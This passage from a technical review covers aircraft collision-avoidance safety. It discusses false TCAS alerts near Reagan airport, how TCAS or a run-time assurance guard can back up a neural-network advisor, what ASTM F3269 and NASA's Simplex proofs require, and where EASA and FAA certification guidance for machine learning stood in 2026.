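The method also assumes a single, stationary transmitter. In simulations that met this assumption, the median error was 855 metres for the kind of interference that Longo and colleagues think most plausible. The real error may well be larger, because about a third of the real bearings were outliers, whereas the simulations gave only 10% of bearings a gross error.

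The two explanations overlap, since both involve a transmitter on the ground. Longo and colleagues note that their location is compatible with a counter-drone system, but that finding a transmitter does not show who operated it or why. The steady altitude suggests a structured signal more than random noise, but a test transmitter could produce one without anyone intending to alarm airliners. On the public evidence, the FAA's account of the source is stronger, because it rests on direct radio measurements and the agency's head confirmed it. It is still unknown whether anyone meant to create false traffic.

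The Department of Homeland Security told Congress in April 2025 that it had begun an internal investigation, but the findings do not appear to be public. The House Oversight Committee's *The DCA Incident* (2025), a December report on military flights around the airport, does not mention the March alerts.

### The warning in January 2025

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) had published an advisory about TCAS II on 21 January, less than six weeks before the alerts. It followed a laboratory demonstration in which Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024, *On a Collision Course*) produced false resolution advisories on certified equipment.

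OPSGROUP's summary of the advisory lists two weaknesses. The first could make nonexistent aircraft appear and trigger unwanted advisories. CISA rated its severity 6.1 out of 10 and knew of no way to remove it. The second, rated 8.1, could disable resolution advisories on some older installations, and operators can fix it by upgrading the transponder or moving to ACAS X.

Longo, Ratto and colleagues report that CISA considered both weaknesses unlikely to be exploited outside a laboratory, and they see the events at Reagan as evidence against this. If the FAA is right about the cause, the events were not an attack, so they do not show that attacks are likely. However, the events show that false resolution advisories can reach airliners in normal service, and TCAS responds to a false track the same way whether an attack or an accident causes it.

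ACAS Xa would not obviously have done better, because it also relies on replies to its interrogations and uses them to decide which broadcasts to trust.

### Letting TCAS override a network

Suppose an aircraft carries both a network and TCAS, and TCAS has the final say. The benefit depends on where the error is:

| What is wrong | Network's advice | TCAS's advice | Effect of the override |
|---|---|---|---|
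| The network's logic | Wrong | Right | Corrects the error |
| Data that only the network uses | Wrong | Right | Corrects the error |
| Data that both use | Wrong | Wrong | No protection |
| Data that only TCAS uses | Right | Wrong | Replaces good advice with bad |

Designers might overlook the last row. If one of the aircraft at Reagan had carried a network using data from an on-board radar, the network might have correctly advised "clear of conflict", but TCAS would have overridden it and issued a descent advisory close to the ground.

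When the data are sound, though, TCAS has an advantage as a fallback for a network that advises turns. A near mid-air collision requires the aircraft to be close both horizontally and vertically, so a climb or descent can prevent one even if the network keeps advising the wrong turn. ACAS Xu already works on this principle, calculating vertical and horizontal manoeuvres separately so that the aircraft can carry out both at once. The fallback then only has to determine whether the aircraft need more vertical separation, without judging whether the network is wrong.

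TCAS cannot act in every encounter. Under ICAO's standard, it issues no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground, where many drones fly. TCAS II's nominal warning time ranges from 15 seconds at low altitude to 35 seconds at high altitude, so the network might give bad advice for some time before TCAS intervenes. In the simplified climb from the shield illustration, an aircraft gains 250 feet in 15 seconds, including a five-second delay. That would prevent an NMAC with an intruder that stays level, but perhaps not with one that descends or also climbs.

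The same reasoning applies to agents that keep aircraft apart at longer range, such as Aziz and Wei's, which relies on TCAS or ACAS X as a last resort. A rule-based system such as NASA's DAIDALUS could also back up a learned agent. Its formally checked calculations would add protection against the agent's mistakes, and its allowance for sensor error would cover small errors in the data. But DAIDALUS uses tracks from the aircraft's sensors. If the agent uses the same tracks, a track for a nonexistent aircraft would cause errors in both.

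### Comparing independent sensors

An aircraft with a second, independent sensor also needs a rule for what to do when the sensors disagree. Suppose each sensor independently misses 1% of real intruders and reports a nonexistent one in 0.1% of encounters:

| Rule for accepting an intruder | Real intruders missed | Encounters with a false intruder |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | 1% | 0.1% |
| Either of two sensors | 0.01% | 0.2% |
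| Both of two sensors | 2% | 0.0001% |
| At least two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

The last column cautiously assumes that any two false reports would appear to describe the same aircraft. With two sensors, a designer has to choose between more false alarms and more missed aircraft. Three sensors can reduce both compared with one, for the same reason that Al-Eryani's monitor needs a third source to identify which source is corrupted.

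Events near Reagan show that requiring sensors to agree is risky, because they can disagree about a real aircraft. A rule that ignored every intruder without an ADS-B broadcast would have removed the false aircraft in March, but also the Army helicopter in the January collision, which was not broadcasting either. On 1 May 2025, two airliners went around because of another Army helicopter. That one was broadcasting, but the House Oversight Committee reports that controllers at the airport received inconclusive position data from their various sources.

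Crews also have difficulty telling whether an advisory is caused by a real aircraft. Later in March 2025, a Delta crew leaving Reagan followed a resolution advisory and then asked the controller whether there had been "an actual aircraft" below them. There had been, as Air Force jets were flying past Arlington Cemetery. Crews could not tell this case from the one on 1 March by the advisories alone, and pilots have to respond at once, even if a controller has told them something different. At Reagan on 1 March, the controllers' radar and what the crews could see outside provided independent evidence, but TCAS could not use it.

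ACAS Xu comes closer to having independent sensors, with interrogation, broadcasts and radar. The first two are not fully separate, because the same transponder often sends both the replies and the broadcasts, and the altitude in both comes from the intruder. Radar depends least on the intruder's equipment.

EUROCONTROL says ACAS Xu matches the tracks from all its sensors and then selects one track for each intruder. A monitor that receives only the selected track cannot compare it with the tracks from the other sensors. To use the radar as an independent check, engineers would have to connect the monitor to the separate tracks before ACAS Xu selects one.

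## What must a guard demonstrate before regulators accept it?

A guard with its own radar track still needs a regulator's approval before it can enter ordinary service. For conventional avionics software, engineers provide the evidence by deriving the system's requirements from the aircraft's, deriving the requirements for each piece of code from the system's, and verifying every step. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, explains that this method fails for a neural network because nobody can trace its thousands of weights back to a requirement.

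With run-time assurance, engineers produce the usual evidence for the monitor, the switch and the fallback, but not for the neural network. If those three parts always keep the aircraft within safe limits, the regulator doesn't need to know why the network gives particular advice. Engineers could also retrain the network after approval without repeating most of the work.

### What ASTM F3269 asks of each part

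The main standard for this approach is F3269, from the standards organisation ASTM International. The first edition, in 2017, covered uncrewed aircraft, and a second followed in 2021. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, describe a draft of the second edition, so the final wording may differ. The draft calls the network the "complex function" and surrounds it with four parts:

- The input manager checks incoming data for validity and consistency, and passes on only data that the guard may rely on.
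- The safety monitor watches the network's output, the behaviour of the whole aircraft, or both. It has to give the switch one unambiguous choice.
- The switch connects the chosen source to the aircraft.
- The recovery function is the fallback. It may perform less well than the network, but it has to work safely everywhere the network operates.

All four need the assurance level that the network's function would require. Aviation has five such levels, based on the severity of the hazard, from catastrophic to no effect on safety. If a fault in the network's function could be catastrophic, the guard needs the most rigorous level. The standard therefore shifts the assurance work from the network to the guard without making it less rigorous.

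Designers must also show that, for every condition in which the network may operate, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must develop one or forbid operation in that condition.

An operator can keep a drone out of busy airspace, but can't prevent an intruder from first appearing 8,000 feet ahead. In the shield illustration, no advisory was safe with 8 seconds left. A claim of coverage would therefore have to address both how early the sensors detect intruders and what the guard does afterwards.

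### What NASA proved about the Simplex pattern

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, proved that the Simplex pattern is safe under stated conditions. They work at NASA and used PVS, a program that checks every step of a proof. Let $S$ be the safety rule, $M$ the condition that the monitor tests, and $G$ a condition from which the backup can safely take over. The monitor tests $M$ at least once every $\tau$ seconds. The system always obeys $S$ if designers can prove three things:

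1. At the start, $S$ is true, and so is $M$ or $G$.
2. From any safe state, whatever the network does before the next test leaves $S$ true, along with $M$ or $G$.
3. From any state in $G$, the backup keeps $S$ true for as long as it runs.

Only the second condition involves the network. Since nobody knows what the network will do, designers prove this condition for every behaviour within a stated limit, such as a maximum speed. The third condition requires a verified backup controller, although Black-Box Simplex does not need the backup to be verified.

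One of NASA's examples is a drone that meets an intruder head on. The backup accelerates sideways at a rate $A$ while the drone continues forward. The two must stay more than a distance $D$ apart, either along the route or across it. Moving $D$ sideways takes $\sqrt{2D/A}$ seconds, and if neither aircraft exceeds a speed of $V_{\max}$, the gap closes at no more than $2V_{\max}$. The network may therefore stay in control only while the distance ahead is greater than

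$$D + 2V_{\max}\left(\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2D}{A}}\right)$$

With $D$ at 500 feet, a top speed of 200 feet per second, a sideways acceleration of 8 feet per second squared and one test per second, the distance is about 5,370 feet. Each extra second between tests adds 400 feet, so engineers can use the proof to work out how often the sensors have to report. In another example, with one drone following another, the designers found while attempting a proof that they had to add a limit on $\tau$.

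The intruder in the head-on example never moves sideways. The measurements are also exact, because the monitor's test and the aircraft's motion use the same variables. If real data overstated the distance by 1,000 feet, the backup could start so late that the drone would have moved only about 300 feet sideways, instead of 500, by the time the intruder was 500 feet ahead.

Slagel and colleagues also analyzed a version in which the network can regain control. They proved that this version stays safe and that, in at least one possible run but not necessarily all, the backup can return the aircraft to a state where the network may resume. They don't address the difficulties of deploying such a system in industry, so the proof supports the logic of the design, but the hardware and software must be verified separately.

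### Is the monitor simpler than the network?

The certification argument depends on the guard being easier to verify than the network. The FAA lists three questions that research on run-time assurance must answer: whether the designers built the right model for judging the network, how confident anyone can be in the backup's guarantee, and why the backup isn't the primary system if it can guarantee safety.

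The last question, why the network is needed at all, is easy to answer for the rover with emergency brakes, because braking alone can't get the rover to its destination. It is harder to answer for collision avoidance, because the network's only job is to keep aircraft apart. A backup that can do this in every encounter could replace the network, unless it alerts too often or sends aircraft too far off their routes. The case for replacement is strong for networks that imitate the ACAS Xu tables. Boniol and colleagues' decision diagrams already give the tables' exact advice, so a designer would need a specific reason to keep the network.

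A monitor's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. A shield stored on a grid can take up far more memory than the network it guards, but engineers can check its entries one by one. The formulas that Jeannin and colleagues derived for climb and descent advisories are short, and a theorem prover has already checked them. GUARDIAN is much harder to verify because it runs a tool for analysing neural networks at every step, and under F3269 that tool would need the same assurance level as the rest of the guard. A check that runs the network several times and takes a vote is the hardest to verify, since the monitor then includes the unverified network.

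### Hazards that the guard adds or leaves

Switching between the network and the fallback can itself endanger an aircraft, because their alternating turns can cancel out. Nagarajan and colleagues say designers must deal with such rapid switching and with system delays. Multiple monitors can also issue conflicting commands, such as a climb to avoid terrain and a descent to avoid traffic. The draft requires a clear order of priority, but Nagarajan and colleagues want more research on how to choose it.

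A fallback that is acceptable in one operation may be dangerous in another. The draft's appendices describe, for example, a German cargo drone whose guard ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area. Ending the flight can reduce the risk to people on the ground when the drone flies over unpopulated land, but it would not protect passengers on an aircraft.

Nor does a guard excuse an untested network. Suppose the network gives dangerous advice in a fraction $p_N$ of encounters, and the guard independently fails to correct a fraction $p_G$ of that advice. The share of encounters that remain dangerous is

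$$p_N \times p_G$$

If a guard fails once in 1,000 times, a network that is wrong in one encounter in 10 leaves one dangerous encounter in 10,000. Reducing the network's error rate to one in 10,000 leaves one dangerous encounter in 10 million. Testing the network also provides some support for the certification argument. Nagarajan and colleagues cite earlier work on autopilots that would give designers partial credit for such testing.

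Run-time assurance is inappropriate when no backup can act in time, as in Hobbs and colleagues' example of a wingman who is already too close to turn away. If the sensors usually detect intruders that late, the safety evidence would have to come from better sensors, tighter operating limits or the network itself, rather than from a switch to a backup. A guard is also a poor choice if its model is so uncertain that it must intervene constantly, since crews may then turn it off.

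### Treating the table as the specification

For a safety net, engineers show that the network and its stored corrections together give the right answer everywhere, rather than bounding a network that could give any output. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* introduced the design in 2021, and Gabreau and colleagues set out the full assurance case in 2022. According to Christensen and colleagues, the case uses the lookup table as the formal specification, so comparing the system's advice with the whole table amounts to a complete test against the requirements.

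Christensen and colleagues connected this argument to guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA wants "learning assurance", which is evidence that training has produced a model that behaves as intended. They consider three of its objectives especially important:

| EASA objective | What it asks for | What the safety net offers |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | A numerical limit on how much performance drops on new inputs | No errors at any grid point |
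| LM-10 | Verification of the trained model against its requirements | A comparison with every table entry |
| IMP-11 | The same verification for the model as implemented | The same comparison |

LM-04 concerns generalisation, how well a network handles inputs it did not see in training. Engineers usually estimate this by holding back some data for testing, but the statistical limits they can derive for large networks are too loose to be useful. A safety net avoids the problem because it rounds every input to a grid point, and the table lists every grid point. Christensen and colleagues therefore trained and tested their networks on the same complete data, which would be a serious mistake in most machine learning.

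The mapping is the paper's own proposal and does not imply EASA's approval. To satisfy IMP-11, engineers would also have to repeat the comparison on the code that will run on the aircraft.

EASA's newer draft guidance splits LM-04 into a limit derived in advance and a check made afterwards. The complete comparison satisfies the second part. Christensen and colleagues call the split an advantage but accept that the statistical limits are still too loose to satisfy the first part for large networks. An applicant would have to persuade EASA that the later check makes up for the loose limits.

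Exact agreement also does not show that the input is accurate. If the measured state differs from the true one, the system can pass every comparison and still give the wrong advice.

A common suggestion is to monitor the inputs as well. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, discusses checking in flight that inputs resemble those expected during development, and considers this essential for guaranteeing performance on new data. The check could catch a camera image unlike any in the training set, but it would pass a nonexistent intruder at an ordinary distance and speed, because that would look like normal traffic.

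### Where the rules stood in late 2026

EASA published the second issue of its guidance in March 2024, covering systems that assist people or work with them. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The third issue adds reinforcement learning and automation with no person present, so it matters for agents that keep aircraft apart without a lookup table. EASA (2026) still called it a proposal in a September paper for a conference of aviation authorities.

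These papers are guidance. EASA began a separate process for making binding rules in November 2025, when it proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply those specifications to different areas of aviation.

SAE International and the European organisation EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE). EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Its working group's page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027. Designers of a network that copies a table will therefore probably have a usable standard sooner than designers of an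 agent trained by reinforcement learning.

The FAA expects its existing regulations will be adequate for networks that do not change in service, and considers systems that keep learning in flight a research matter. For now, it agrees the detailed criteria with each applicant. Its 2024 roadmap scheduled two draft policies for the end of that year, an evaluation of run-time assurance for late 2025 and a paper on specific uses for early 2026, but gave no date for general guidance on how to comply. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on 28 September 2026. The FAA may have finished or postponed the planned policies by then. A US research report published in June, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still recommended new standards and certification processes, although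 the project behind it ended in 2024.

### Who has to show that the data are true?

Nagarajan and colleagues do not describe a rule requiring the monitor to use a different data source from the network. The closest requirement is that the input manager must protect the monitor from unreliable data. It can compare two independent sources, but with only one it can only check whether the data are plausible. The false aircraft near Reagan held a steady altitude in nearly all the messages, so an input manager that received only transponder replies might well have accepted it.

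Security specialists mostly handle deliberate corruption. In its September paper, EASA asks how an organisation will detect and manage cyber threats, drifting data and misuse after a system enters service. EUROCAE plans a separate report on information security for AI, also due at the end of 2026. Aircraft security already has standards, ED-202B/DO-326B and ED-203A/DO-356A. Papageorgiou (2026), in *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published*, announced a document that answers the industry's questions about applying them.

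The division makes sense because assessing an attack takes different skills from assessing a network. But the guard's designers need to learn from the security assessment which data sources an attacker could reach and how far the attacker could shift each measurement. Guards such as GUARDIAN and Al-Eryani's monitor depend on assumptions about both. If nobody passes these findings on, the safety team may assume that the data are sound while the security team assumes that the monitor will catch any bad data.
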